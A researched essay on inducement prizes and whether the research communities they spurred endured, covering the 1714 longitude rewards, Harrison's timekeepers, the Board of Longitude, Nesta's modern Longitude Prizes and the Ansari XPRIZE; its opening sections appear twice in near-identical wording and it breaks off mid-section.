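# Inducement prizes and whether the research communities they created lasted

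## What an inducement prize is and how to judge whether its community lasted

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for solving a stated problem and pays only for results. The British Parliament offered one in 1714 for a method of finding longitude at sea. *Federal Prize Competitions*, a 2020 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, gives two later examples. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs for a better way of preserving food for its troops. In 1809 it paid Nicolas Appert, whose method of heating food in airtight jars became the basis of canning. In 1919 the businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh collected it in 1927.

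Large prizes have multiplied since 1970, and sponsors have used them to encourage work on private spaceflight, driverless vehicles and, more recently, AI. Some sponsors wanted a working machine but also hoped that the contest would draw people to a neglected problem and that those people would keep working on it. To judge whether they did, one has to look at what the entrants were doing years after the award and who was paying them.

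### The terms

A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards work already done, and nobody sets a problem beforehand. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, found no agreed definitions in the literature. Inducement prizes are also called challenge prizes, innovation contests and research tournaments.

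Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for work before anyone knows the result, while pull funding pays for the result itself. Prizes are one form of pull funding, and another is the advance market commitment, in which a donor promises to buy a fixed amount of a product at a fixed price. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, launched the first in 2007, with $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. It paid per dose under ten-year supply contracts, so the firms that met its terms had a customer for years afterwards. Most prizes pay a lump sum and don't guarantee any later sales.

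The purse is the total money a prize offers. The Ansari XPRIZE, a contest for private spaceflight, had a purse of $10 million. The win condition is the rule that decides whether an entry has won. To win the Ansari XPRIZE, a non-governmental team had to be the first to send a reusable crewed craft to an altitude of 100 km twice within two weeks. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, calls this a "first-to-achieve" prize. A "best-in-class" prize, in his terms, sets a minimum standard and rewards whoever performs best above it, typically at a public event for all entrants. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran its races for driverless vehicles this way. The National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) had already made much the same distinction, and warned that picking the best entry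 is likely to take more complex and more subjective judging than checking whether someone has reached a goal.

### Why sponsors use prizes

A grant funder has to choose recipients before the work begins, which is hard in an unfamiliar field. According to the National Research Council, DARPA and other agencies had trouble in the 1990s finding and contracting with innovative companies in fast-moving sectors and in fields new to the agency. A prize sponsor does not have to choose in advance and can let candidates come forward. DARPA's 2005 race drew 195 applicants, including 35 universities and three high schools. According to Kay, the organisers of the Ansari XPRIZE went further by keeping the purse too small to interest traditional aerospace companies.

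The sponsor also pays only if somebody succeeds. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert by itself. No vehicle finished the course, and DARPA kept the money. The entrants bear the risk of failure, and together they often spend more than the purse. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that contests with prizes of $100,000 or more typically draw private spending of two to ten times the purse, though they did not check the figures behind the guess.

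Researchers disagree about whether that is a point in favour of prizes. Zorina Khan, an economic historian at Bowdoin College and the best-known sceptic in this literature, counts it against them because the sponsor benefits from the whole field's efforts but pays for only one solution, while society bears the cost of everything the losers spent. Kudymowa and colleagues are not persuaded, because losing teams learn things and may go on to sell what they built. I think Khan's complaint is strong if the losers drop the work after the contest, but their spending looks more like an investment if they carry on.

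## What an inducement prize is and how to judge whether its community lasted

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for solving a stated problem and pays only for results. The British Parliament offered one in 1714 for a method of finding longitude at sea. *Federal Prize Competitions*, a 2020 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, gives two later examples. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs for a better way of preserving food for its troops. In 1809 it paid Nicolas Appert, whose method of heating food in airtight jars became the basis of canning. In 1919 the businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927.

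Large prizes have multiplied since 1970, and sponsors have used them to encourage private spaceflight, driverless vehicles and, more recently, AI research. Some of these sponsors wanted a working machine but also hoped the contest would draw people to a neglected problem and keep them working on it. To judge whether it did, one has to look at what the entrants were doing years after the award and who was paying them.

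### The terms

A recognition prize rewards work already done. The Nobel Prizes, for example, are awarded for past achievements, and nobody states a problem beforehand. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, found no agreed definitions in the literature, and inducement prizes are also called challenge prizes, innovation contests and research tournaments.

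Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for work before anyone knows the result, while pull funding pays for the result. Pull funding includes prizes and advance market commitments, in which a donor promises to buy a fixed amount of a product at a fixed price. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, launched the first advance market commitment in 2007, with $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. A prize usually pays a lump sum and then ends, and most prizes include no contract for later purchases. Gavi's commitment came with ten-year supply contracts, so the firms that met its terms had a paying customer for years.

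The purse is the total money a prize offers, which was $10 million for the Ansari XPRIZE, a contest for private spaceflight. The win condition is the rule that decides whether an entry has won. To win the Ansari XPRIZE, a non-governmental team had to be the first to send a reusable crewed craft to an altitude of 100 km twice within two weeks. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, calls this a "first-to-achieve" prize. His other type, "best-in-class", sets a minimum standard and rewards whoever performs best above it, typically at a public event with all the entrants. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran its races for driverless vehicles this way. The National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) makes much the same distinction and warns that picking the best entry is likely to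 take more complex and more subjective judging than checking whether someone has reached a goal.

### Why sponsors use prizes

A grant funder has to choose recipients before the work begins, which is hard in an unfamiliar field. In the 1990s, according to the National Research Council, DARPA and other agencies had trouble finding and contracting with innovative companies in fast-moving sectors and in fields new to the agency. A prize sponsor doesn't have to choose in advance and can let candidates come forward. DARPA's 2005 race drew 195 applicants, including 35 universities and three high schools. According to Kay, the organisers of the Ansari XPRIZE went further by keeping the purse too small to interest traditional aerospace companies.

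The sponsor also pays only if somebody succeeds. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert by itself. No vehicle finished the course, and DARPA kept the money. The entrants bear the risk of failure, and together they often spend more than the purse. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that the average contest with a prize of $100,000 or more draws private spending of two to ten times the purse, though they did not check the figures behind the guess.

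A prize sponsor benefits from the efforts of the whole field but pays for only one solution, and economists disagree about whether that is a point in favour of prizes. Zorina Khan, an economic historian at Bowdoin College and a prominent sceptic, counts it against them because society bears the cost of everything the losers spent. Kudymowa and colleagues reply that losing teams learn things and may go on to sell what they built. Khan's objection is strong if the losers drop the work after the contest, but if they carry on, their spending looks more like an investment.

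Prizes also attract publicity. The Ansari XPRIZE had collected more than five billion "media impressions" by the time a team won it, according to a figure Kay cites. Such attention costs money beyond the purse. Jim English, who wrote a book on the economics of prestige, told the consultancy McKinsey that a $50,000 award might cost $500,000 or more a year to run.

### The entrant's calculation

An entrant deciding whether to compete faces a sum that goes roughly like this:

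expected gain = (p × V) + F + B − C

Here p is the chance of winning, V the purse, F the value of the fame, B the value of later business, and C the cost of the work. F and B are outside the bracket because an entrant can have some of both without winning. Fiona Murray and colleagues studied a prize for fuel-efficient cars and found teams competing for publicity, credibility and access to funds and testing facilities, much of which they could get even if they lost.

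The terms depend on one another. A bigger purse draws more rivals, as the National Research Council pointed out, and more rivals mean a smaller p. If ten equally good teams compete for $1 million, each can expect $100,000. If doubling the purse also doubles the field, each can still expect $100,000, so the sponsor gets more entrants but the contest is no more attractive to each of them. The Council also observed that the purse can be smaller when the goal lies close to an existing market, which in the formula means a larger B and a smaller C.

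In practice, entrants often spend more than they win in prize money. Scaled Composites spent about $30 million to win the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE, and Masten Space Systems spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million in a NASA-backed contest for lunar landers. Even if both had been certain to win (p = 1), the purses would have left them $20 million and $1.35 million short. Either they misjudged the cost or they expected a lot from F and B. Scaled Composites did get later business, a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic for a fleet of suborbital craft.

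On the day after the award the sum changes. The purse has gone, so p × V is zero for everybody, winner included. The money already spent no longer matters either, because stopping will not bring it back. What matters is whether another year of work pays for itself, and an entrant who thinks this way carries on only if

f + b > c

where the small letters stand for next year's fame, business and cost. The cost may well have fallen, since the team now owns a machine and knows how to run it. But fame fades quickly once the cameras leave. That puts most of the weight on b, which is to say on a follow-on buyer: a customer, employer or funder ready to pay for the work once the prize is over. Where the purse was the only reward, the left-hand side is zero and the work stops. The result is a one-time entry, work done for the contest and dropped when the contest ended.

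The presence of a buyer should therefore be a strong predictor of how long the work continues, and the size of the prize a weak one. A sponsor can keep teams working longer without a buyer by holding the contest again. The lunar lander contest carried its unclaimed money over from year to year, and several teams came back. The extra time may help when a buyer is slow to commit, but teams still need one to continue after the last round.

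The formula fits a company better than it fits a student. Many entrants in Kay's cases were volunteers, students and independent inventors who wanted to work on something normally closed to them, and some such people will keep working unpaid for a while. Losing does not always drive them away. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), Niki Kittur of Carnegie Mellon University described a contest whose organisers invited the losers to advise the finalists. About 85 percent expressed interest, and over 40 percent served as advisers. But the contest was still running, so this is only weak evidence about whether entrants stay involved in the years after a contest ends.

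### Four tests

Whether a sponsor paid the prize is a poor guide to the contest's lasting effects. DARPA regarded its 2004 race as a success even though nobody won, because so many researchers and students had taken up the problem. Murray and colleagues point out the reverse case, in which a prize is won but still misses some of its most important aims.

Kay advises sponsors to evaluate a prize at several points in time, since some effects appear only months or years later. He would count, among other things, startups that continue past the deadline and research programmes that change direction. In practice, evaluations tend to come soon after the prize. The NASA office that runs contests for the agency's engineers follows up after one year, when a team may still be relying on the publicity and the last of its sponsors' money.

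A lasting community, in the sense that matters here, is a group that still works on the problem years after the last award, draws its pay from other sources, and includes people who never competed. Four questions test for one:

1. Are entrants still working on the problem five and ten years later? The thing to follow is people, because a team can dissolve while its members take the same problem to new employers.
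2. Who pays them? If the answer is the original sponsor, through yet another contest, the work has not yet had to stand without the prize.
3. Have people joined who never competed? A group made up only of former contestants can do nothing but shrink.
4. Do shared tools, data, journals or meetings survive? These let a newcomer start from where the contestants left off.

A case from the National Research Council shows why the wording "on the problem" matters. The Royal Aeronautical Society's Kremer Prizes for human-powered flight led a group of engineers at MIT to form a team. The team went on to build the Daedalus, which flew more than 72 miles under human power from Crete to Santorini in 1988. Its core then became a company making robotic aircraft for high-altitude atmospheric research. These people stayed together and found customers, but for a different kind of aircraft, so the company's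 survival is not evidence of a lasting community in human-powered flight.

A prize may also leave behind an industry or a craft trade rather than a research community. Companies in an industry sell a product and have reason to keep their methods secret. Craftsmen make a known device and teach the skill to apprentices, perhaps with little change for generations. Both can employ former contestants and take on newcomers for decades. Members of a research community, however, publish their results so that outsiders can check them and build on them, which is why a separate question covers journals, open data and meetings.

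A prize may leave any one of these without the others, or it may leave only a single firm. The European Commission's first inducement prize, for better ways to formulate, preserve or transport vaccines, went to the biotechnology company CureVac. Barbara Kowatsch, a former Commission official, told the National Academies workshop that the prize was a great success story, citing the company's later growth and the foundation money it attracted. She may be right, but her account doesn't mention the other entrants.

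### Additionality

A field can pass all four tests even if the prize contributed nothing to it. The work that would not have happened without the prize is called its additionality. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask whether a technology would have appeared anyway, whether the prize brought it forward, and whether a grant or contract would have produced something similar. The answers can differ for the same prize. A contest might start a field five years early, which is worth having even if the difference is no longer visible thirty years later. A contest might also achieve more than doing nothing but less than spending the same money on grants.

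Settling these questions would require knowing how the same field would have developed without the prize, and there is rarely a control group. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, published a review called *The impact of innovation inducement prizes* in 2013. According to its summary, which The Living Library reprints, even the few studies that measure innovation rarely deal with additionality, meaning whether the prize produced innovation that would not have happened otherwise.

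Comparisons are sometimes possible. To judge Gavi's vaccine commitment, Michael Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine, which the commitment covered, with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. In poorer countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine did. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two vaccines would otherwise have spread at the same speed.

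The nearest equivalent for prizes themselves is Sigurdson's doctoral study of DARPA's 2005 desert robot race, a study Kudymowa and colleagues rate highly. He matched scientists who took part with similar scientists who did not, and compared how each group's publishing changed afterwards. The participants went on to work with more coauthors and with more people from other disciplines. This is evidence that the race changed how they worked, though people who chose to enter may have differed from their colleagues in ways that publication records don't capture. Having more coauthors also does not establish that the field would have been smaller without the race.

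Most claims of success rest on much less evidence. At the same workshop, Lynn Buquo of NASA reported that the agency had run over 300 challenges and that more than 90 percent had produced usable solutions. That count comes from the office that runs the challenges, and ordinary contracts might have produced some of the same solutions. Defense Media Network credits DARPA's 2015 contest for humanoid robots with helping to create "a can-do research community", but offers no comparison to robotics before the contest or elsewhere. DARPA's driving races were, by Kay's account, only a small share of the agency's research activity in that area, and teams could draw on government-funded resources. Some of what followed the races may therefore have resulted from push funding that would have been provided anyway.

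Lists of famous cases also make prizes as a class look more successful than they are. People remember the Orteig Prize because Lindbergh landed in Paris, but Khan found in the records of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century prize-giving institutions that they never paid out most of the prizes they offered. Kudymowa and colleagues suspect a similar bias in the modern record, since contests that drew few entrants and little press are less likely to be studied. Within a single case, the best check is often to find out who was already working on the problem before the announcement, who was paying them, and whether those who came later had any connection with the contest.

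## The longitude rewards of 1714 to 1828 and the modern Longitude Prize

People were trying to find longitude at sea long before Parliament offered a reward. The Royal Society, Britain's scientific academy, took up the problem soon after its founding in 1660, and Charles II set up the Royal Observatory at Greenwich in 1675 largely to solve it. Spain, the Dutch Republic and France had already offered prizes, according to *Why innovation prizes fail* (Works in Progress, 2022). In 1707 a British fleet mistook its position and struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly, killing some 2,000 sailors.

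Seven years later the mathematicians William Whiston and Humphrey Ditton petitioned Parliament for a reward, which they hoped to collect themselves. MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem* describes their scheme. Ships anchored along the main sea routes would fire shells timed to burst at a known height, and passing crews would use the delay between the flash and the bang to work out how far away they were.

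### Time, distance and the 1714 Act

A navigator can get latitude from the height of the Sun or a star above the horizon. Longitude is harder because it amounts to a difference in time. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if it is noon on the ship while a clock set before departure reads three in the afternoon, the ship is 45 degrees west of its home port. The answer is only as good as the clock, and the cost of an error at the equator is easy to work out:

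360 degrees = 24 hours = 86,400 seconds, so 1 degree = 240 seconds

1 degree = 60 nautical miles, so 1 nautical mile = 4 seconds

A clock that loses three seconds a day is two minutes slow after forty days at sea, which makes the ship's calculated position wrong by 30 nautical miles.

Parliament used the same scale in the Longitude Act of 1714. It promised £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree (60 nautical miles, or four minutes of clock time), £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree (40 miles) and £20,000 for half a degree (30 miles, or two minutes). The top sum would have paid a skilled tradesman for more than 600 years, according to the American Institute of Physics article *Book spotlight* (2025). Half of any reward was due when the commissioners who judged the schemes agreed that a method worked up to 80 miles from shore. The other half depended on a voyage to the West Indies.

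The Act left the method open. Isaac Newton had advised Parliament that several methods, including a clock that could keep time at sea, were "true in the theory, but difficult to execute". Putting them into practice cost money, so Parliament also let the commissioners spend up to £2,000 on experiments and pay smaller sums for schemes that missed the standard but were still useful. In the opening section's terms, the Act combined pull funding with a little push funding.

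For a long time neither the rewards nor the commissioners achieved much. The commissioners individually turned down more than a hundred weak proposals, and first met as a body in 1737, when the carpenter John Harrison brought them a clock.

### John Harrison's timekeepers

John Harrison, from Barrow upon Humber, had taught himself clockmaking. By the late 1720s he had built longcase clocks that kept time to within a second a month, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. A pendulum cannot keep good time on a rolling ship, so in his first marine timekeeper, H1, he used two linked balances that the ship's motion did not disturb. He took it to Lisbon in 1736. On the way home the officers sighted a headland they thought was Start Point, but Harrison correctly told them it was the Lizard and the ship was 60 miles off course.

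The commissioners agreed to pay Harrison £500 for a better clock, half of it in advance. He built H2 but found a fault in its balances and never sent it to sea. He worked on H3 for 19 years, and it still did not keep time well enough. Meanwhile he had asked the London watchmaker John Jefferys to make him a pocket watch with a new kind of balance, and it ran so well that he turned from large clocks to watches. H4, which he finished in 1759, looks like an oversized pocket watch, 13 centimetres across, and ticks five times a second.

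The commissioners, by now known as the Board of Longitude, paid him throughout. Wise (2015), in *The Longitude Reward*, lists the payments, mostly from the naval historian Derek Howse's study of the Board's accounts:

| Year | What Harrison was paid for | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1737 | A better clock than H1 | £250 |
| 1741–1760 | Work on H3 and H4 (six payments of £500) | £3,000 |
| 1762 and 1764 | H4, around its two trials | £2,500 |
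| 1765 | Explaining H4 and handing over his timekeepers | £7,500 |
| 1773 | A further reward, direct from Parliament | £8,750 |
| | Total | £22,000 |

Some sources give a slightly higher total, £23,065. By either figure, Harrison received more than the top reward, though it took him 36 years and he never formally won it.

The quarrel began with the trials. Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica in the winter of 1761–62, and on arrival it was 5.1 seconds slow, an error of less than a mile and a half. The Board was not satisfied with one good result and asked for a second trial. On the voyage to Barbados in 1764, H4 was 39.2 seconds out after 47 days, an error of just under 10 nautical miles, well within the limit of 30 for the full £20,000.

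The Board accepted the figures but recommended new terms, which Parliament enacted in 1765. Harrison would get £10,000, less the £2,500 he had already received for H4, once he had explained how the watch worked. He would get the rest when it was clear that other makers could produce equally good timekeepers. That August he took H4 apart in front of six experts and answered their questions for a week, and in October the Board paid him the £7,500.

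The second half of the reward proved harder to win. H4 performed badly in a ten-month test at Greenwich, and Harrison disputed the results. The Board hired the watchmaker Larcum Kendall to copy it, and in 1770 a panel judged his watch, K1, identical to the original. Harrison, then in his late seventies, finished another watch, H5, in 1772 and asked the Board to accept H5 and K1 as the two copies it required. The Board insisted that the Harrisons make both. George III tested H5 himself and took the Harrisons' side, and Parliament granted the last £8,750.

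Both sides had a case. A watch that only one man could make would have been of little use to the Navy, and *Why innovation prizes fail* points out that in 1714 "discovering" longitude also meant disclosing the method. But the Act defined its reward tiers by accuracy in miles, and Harrison had met the strictest tier before anyone told him that his reward depended on whether others could copy his work.

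### The Moon as a clock

The Board also had a second method to consider. The Moon circles the sky in about 27 days, moving against the stars by roughly half a degree an hour, so the angle between it and a given star indicates the time, much as a clock hand does. A navigator measures that angle, looks up the Greenwich time at which it should occur, and compares that with local time. Because the Moon moves so slowly, an error of a sixtieth of a degree in the table or the measurement puts the time off by nearly two minutes, and the position by about 27 nautical miles.

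The method therefore needed very accurate tables of the Moon's motion, and in 1755 the Board received some from the German mathematician Tobias Mayer. Mayer was born nine years after the Act, and his friends had to press him to send his work to Britain, so he is a weak example of the reward's effect. Nevil Maskelyne, an astronomer and clergyman, tried the tables on a voyage to St Helena in 1761 and became convinced that the method worked. As Astronomer Royal, he published the first *Nautical Almanac*, for 1767, with precomputed tables of lunar distances. Parliament gave £3,000 to Mayer's widow and £300 to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, whose theorems Mayer had used.

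Seamen used both the Moon and the clock, though Wise presents them as competitors and Maskelyne as the man who blocked the better one. Schaffer (2014), in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, describes the routine on James Cook's Pacific voyages. For a few days at a time the navigator estimated position from speed and heading. Every few weeks he took a fix with the sea clock, and periodically he used the Moon to reset it. The lunar method was laborious and failed whenever the Moon was out of sight, but a clock that stopped or drifted in mid-ocean could not be corrected without an outside reference.

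### The chronometer makers and their customer

Kendall's K1 sailed with Cook from 1772 to 1775. Its daily error never exceeded eight seconds, or two nautical miles, but it had cost £450. In March 1771 a younger watchmaker, John Arnold, offered the Board timekeepers of his own design at 60 guineas (£63) each, about a seventh of K1's price. Cook also carried three of Arnold's timekeepers, but only one was still going at the end of the voyage. Arnold and another London maker, Thomas Earnshaw, needed years more to make cheap chronometers dependable. Thomas Mudge, one of the watchmakers who had seen Harrison dismantle H4, also involved the Board in his own work on marine timekeepers in the 1770s.

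Most of the people who carried on the work had never competed with Harrison for the original reward. It is hard to judge how much of this was due to the reward, because the watchmaking trade already existed. Kendall had been Jefferys's apprentice, and both he and Mudge had worked with George Graham, the clockmaker who vouched for Harrison in the 1730s. These men would have made fine watches without the reward. At most, it turned some of them towards watches for ships, perhaps earlier than commerce would have.

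For decades chronometer makers had no large customer. In 1800 the Royal Navy owned almost no chronometers, and a captain who wanted one had to buy it himself, according to *The Marine Chronometer After Harrison*, a history on a collectors' website that draws on the Observatory's annual reports. Even in the 1820s, neither the Board nor the Admiralty had settled procedures for acquiring and using timekeepers, according to Cambridge Digital Library's archive guide to *Papers regarding the public trials and improvements of clocks and chronometers, 1779-1826*.

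That changed after 1818, when Parliament created the post of Superintendent of Chronometers. In 1821 the job passed to the Astronomer Royal, and the Admiralty announced yearly trials at Greenwich, where it would buy the best chronometer for £300 and the second best for £200. General issue of chronometers to naval ships began in 1825, six decades after H4 reached Barbados. By 1828 good chronometers had become easier to find, and the Admiralty cut the top price to £200.

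The Admiralty ended these trials in 1836. Makers had stopped improving after the first four or so, and some had entered instruments that other people had made. George Airy, the next Astronomer Royal, started a new series in 1840 and ranked each chronometer by a single number:

trial number = (greatest weekly rate − least weekly rate) + 2 × (greatest change from one week to the next)

A chronometer's rate is the time it gains or loses in a week. Its score is the difference between its highest and lowest weekly rates, plus twice the largest change from one week to the next, and the lowest score wins. An instrument that gains between 50 and 54 seconds every week, with its rate never changing by more than 2 seconds between weeks, scores 4 + 4 = 8. One whose rate ranges from a loss of 6 seconds to a gain of 6, and once changes by 10 seconds between weeks, scores 12 + 20 = 32. The first is far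 less accurate but much more useful, because a navigator can correct for a steady gain but not for a jump he cannot foresee.

Makers entered 30 to 50 chronometers a year, competing for a handful of purchases. A good ranking evidently helped them sell the others, and foreign governments also began to buy through Greenwich. The Admiralty thus supplied the later business (*b* in the entrant's calculation) that the 1714 Act had left out. The trials ran until 1914. By then ships could receive time signals by radio, so a chronometer no longer had to keep its rate for months without being checked.

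This was a craft trade with a steady buyer, and it lasted as long as its product was needed. It wasn't quite a research community by the four tests, although the published rankings let any maker see how he compared with the rest.

### From judge to funder

The Board itself came closest to supporting a research community. Parliament added a further £2,000 to its budget for experiments in 1753, another £2,000 in 1761 and up to £5,000 in 1770. In 1774 Parliament repealed most of the earlier Acts, halved the rewards and specified what a claimant had to do. It also widened the Board's duties to cover other instruments and methods of navigation.

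Those duties spread widely, according to *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, Cambridge Digital Library's guide to the Board's archive. The Board hired astronomers for Pacific voyages under Cook, Vancouver and Flinders, and it paid for work on compasses and optical instruments. From 1818 it administered rewards for finding a north-west passage to the Pacific, and in 1822 it agreed to support a new observatory at the Cape of Good Hope. By Schaffer's account, rewards eventually made up only about a third of its total spending. The historian Margaret Schotte, who reviewed *The Board of Longitude* (2025), the first book-length history of the institution, calls the Board Britain's "first standing funding body for science and technology".

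Parliament abolished the Board in 1828 and divided its work between the Admiralty and the Royal Society. The *Nautical Almanac*, the most durable product of the 1714 Act, is still published today. It began as one man's project, provided paid calculation work year after year, and gave any navigator a starting point. It would pass most of the four tests, except that its money came from the state that had offered the reward. The longitude rewards left a lasting field partly because the state continued to fund the work.

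### The lone genius and the committee

Most people who know the story know it from Dava Sobel's *Longitude* (1995), in which a self-taught genius solves the problem alone and a committee of gentlemen cheats him. Economists have relied on the book too, including Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011). Historians who have since worked through the Board of Longitude's papers accept little of her account.

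Harrison had help from other craftsmen and from the establishment. When the curator Jonathan Betts repaired H1 in 2008–09, the brasswork and the marks on the dials showed that other craftsmen had made some of the parts. The establishment's support began almost at once. Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal, saw Harrison on his first visit to London and sent him to Graham, who became his chief ally. A blog post from Royal Museums Greenwich quotes William Harrison's admission that until about 1761 the family had enjoyed the Board's "uniform countenance and protection". That was some 25 years of support before the quarrel, and William had little reason to exaggerate it.

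The charge of cheating has more merit. The Board did add conditions after the trial, and Maskelyne's position was awkward. He favoured the lunar method and had been the astronomer in charge at Barbados. He then became Astronomer Royal, and so a commissioner, in the month the Board met to consider the result. *Why innovation prizes fail* defends him as a tireless scientist who simply wanted more data. That may describe his motives fairly, but a modern prize would not let someone with his conflict of interest be a judge.

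Schaffer reports the historian Rebekah Higgitt's finding that hardly anyone in the eighteenth century spoke of a "Longitude Prize". The Act promised rewards, and the Board often paid them to cover a claimant's costs.

Whether the £20,000 reward mattered is still disputed. *Why innovation prizes fail* concludes that it did very little and credits the small grants instead, since the commissioners waited 23 years for a worthy entrant and then supported him for three decades. The best quantitative evidence is more favourable to the reward. In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, Burton and Nicholas (2017) assembled data on the inventors of marine chronometers. They argue that the large prize attracted key inventors and that the progress payments helped them invest in research. The Act did not forbid patents, and many of these inventors took them out, which Burton and Nicholas think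 encouraged disclosure.

The two accounts are compatible. Harrison travelled 180 miles to London with the reward in view, so it may have drawn him to the problem, but he could not have worked on it for thirty years without the Board's advances. Although the progress payments helped Harrison, Nicholas's 2015 working paper of the same title reports that their timing had no systematic effect on how many inventors entered the field or how many patents they took out.

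The patents also bear on the dispute over disclosure. Harrison feared that if he revealed his methods he would lose his hold over the reward, but a maker with a patent could publish and still be protected. Nicholas also found that patenting increased after the Board closed, as makers kept refining the chronometer. This is some evidence that inventors carried on without the original sponsor, though the Admiralty was buying chronometers by then, and patent counts include only the improvements that somebody expected to sell.

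### The modern Longitude Prizes

In 2014 the innovation foundation Nesta marked the Act's 300th anniversary with a new Longitude Prize. The public voted for antibiotic resistance as its topic. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics without knowing whether an infection is bacterial, because laboratory results take two or three days, and needless prescriptions help bacteria become resistant. The organisers wanted a quick, cheap test that a clinic could use on the spot. A British government notice, the FCDO's *FUNDING* (2016), described a five-year challenge with a £10 million fund, including £8 million for a single winner.

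The modern Longitude Prize took ten years and drew more than 250 teams from 40 countries. By the time the organisers extended the deadline in November 2018, they had given small seed grants, called Discovery Awards, to 29 teams (Longitude Prize, 2018). Some Indian teams could then apply for up to £100,000 more. After the final deadline, in September 2022, the organisers decided to reconsider the entries against a time limit of 60 minutes.

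In June 2024 the organisers gave the £8 million to Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company. According to the Longitude Prize's winner announcement (2024), its machine detects a bacterial urinary infection in 15 minutes and identifies an effective antibiotic in 45. Like the Board in 1765, the organisers changed the terms late, but this time the change may well have helped the winner, since its 45-minute result fell within the 60-minute limit.

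The winner's history is unusually good evidence that the prize prompted work that would not have happened otherwise. Johan Elf, a professor at Uppsala University, told Pathology in Practice, in *Sysmex's rapid UTI test wins £8m Longitude Prize on AMR*, that his laboratory had been developing its measurement technology only to answer questions in basic science until it heard about the prize and saw a medical use for the technology. The team entered in 2015 under another name and founded Astrego in 2017. Elf was praising the prize's funders after winning, but the dates fit his account. His team also received no seed money, according to the Science Museum's *Winner of £8m Longitude Prize will transform fight against superbugs*, so the large purse alone seems to have attracted it. The rules required the winner to spend the money on developing and marketing the test, unless it could show that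 the public would benefit without further work.

Less is known about the other 250 or so teams. The Longitude Prize has publicised the work of four of them. Llusern Scientific in Britain and Module Innovations in India have developed rapid tests for urinary infections. BioAmp in the United States is working on making such tests more sensitive, and GADx in Britain is working on diagnostics for poorer countries. Clinics might buy tests like these whoever won the prize, which gives the teams a reason to continue. But four teams out of about 250 is a small and favourable sample, and nobody can yet apply the five-year test because only two years have passed since the award.

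Challenge Works, the part of Nesta that ran the contest, has since organised a Longitude Prize for technology to help people with dementia and another for research on ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease. The ALS prize opened in June 2025 for teams using AI to find new drug targets. Nearly 100 teams entered, and the organisers chose 20 of them in May 2026, according to the Longitude Prize's announcement (2026). The MND Association (2026), the charity that provides most of the money, says those teams include more than 70 organisations, among them MIT and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

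The ALS prize will pay out £6.5 million of its £7.5 million, or 87 percent, before anybody wins, whereas the antibiotics prize kept 80 percent of its fund for the winner. Harrison had received about 15 percent of his money before H4 first went to sea. Bioscience Today's *£7.5m global prize pushes for ALS drug treatment breakthrough* sets out the stages. The 20 teams have £100,000 each, ten of them will get a further £200,000 each in 2027, and five will get £500,000 each in 2028 to test their targets in the laboratory. The winner will receive £1 million in early 2031.

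For most of the 20 teams, the ALS prize will therefore work like a competitive grant with fewer recipients every year or two. The teams also share a large collection of patient data that the organisers assembled with several existing ALS research projects. Many of the entrants are universities and hospitals that studied the disease before the prize, so their work will probably continue after 2031, but it will be difficult to say how much of it the prize brought about.

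## The Ansari XPRIZE and private suborbital flight

The Ansari XPRIZE reserved its entire $10 million for the first team to succeed, whereas the ALS prize paid entrants along the way. According to Kay, teams had to be at least 90 percent privately funded and could use a government facility only if it was generally available to all teams.

Peter Diamandis, who founded the X Prize Foundation (now XPRIZE), announced the contest in St. Louis in May 1996, with about 20 astronauts attending. He did not yet have enough money to pay a winner. According to Scientific American's *How the Ansari X Prize Altered the Trajectory of Human Spaceflight* (2014), the technology entrepreneur Anousheh Ansari and her brother-in-law Amir agreed to fund the prize in 2002.

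The winning craft had to reach 100 km twice within two weeks and have room for three people. The pilot could fly alone if the craft also carried the weight of two passengers. These flights were suborbital, meaning that the craft climbs to the edge of space, gives its occupants a few minutes of weightlessness and falls back without reaching the speed needed to stay in orbit.

According to The Space Review's *Suborbital spaceflight's crossroads* (2024), the organisers chose passenger flights because a reusable rocket pays for itself only if it flies often, and tourists were the one market that looked big enough to fill so many flights. Companies could start with the easier suborbital trips and then move on to orbit. The plan therefore depended on someone continuing to fly after the award.

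### SpaceShipOne

The winner was Scaled Composites, an aircraft design company in Mojave, California, led by Burt Rutan. A carrier aircraft took the company's craft, SpaceShipOne, to about 14 km and released it. The pilot then lit a motor that burned rubber with nitrous oxide, and the craft coasted up to space. Part of the wing pivoted upwards to slow the descent, and the pilot glided back to the runway.

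Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for all of this. The Space Review's *SpaceShipOne plus two* (2006) puts his spending at about $25 million, while Kay cites $30 million.

Mike Melvill took SpaceShipOne just above 100 km on 21 June 2004, the first time a privately built and funded craft had carried a person into space. That flight did not count towards the prize. Melvill made the first qualifying flight on 29 September, and Brian Binnie made the second on 4 October, which won the $10 million.

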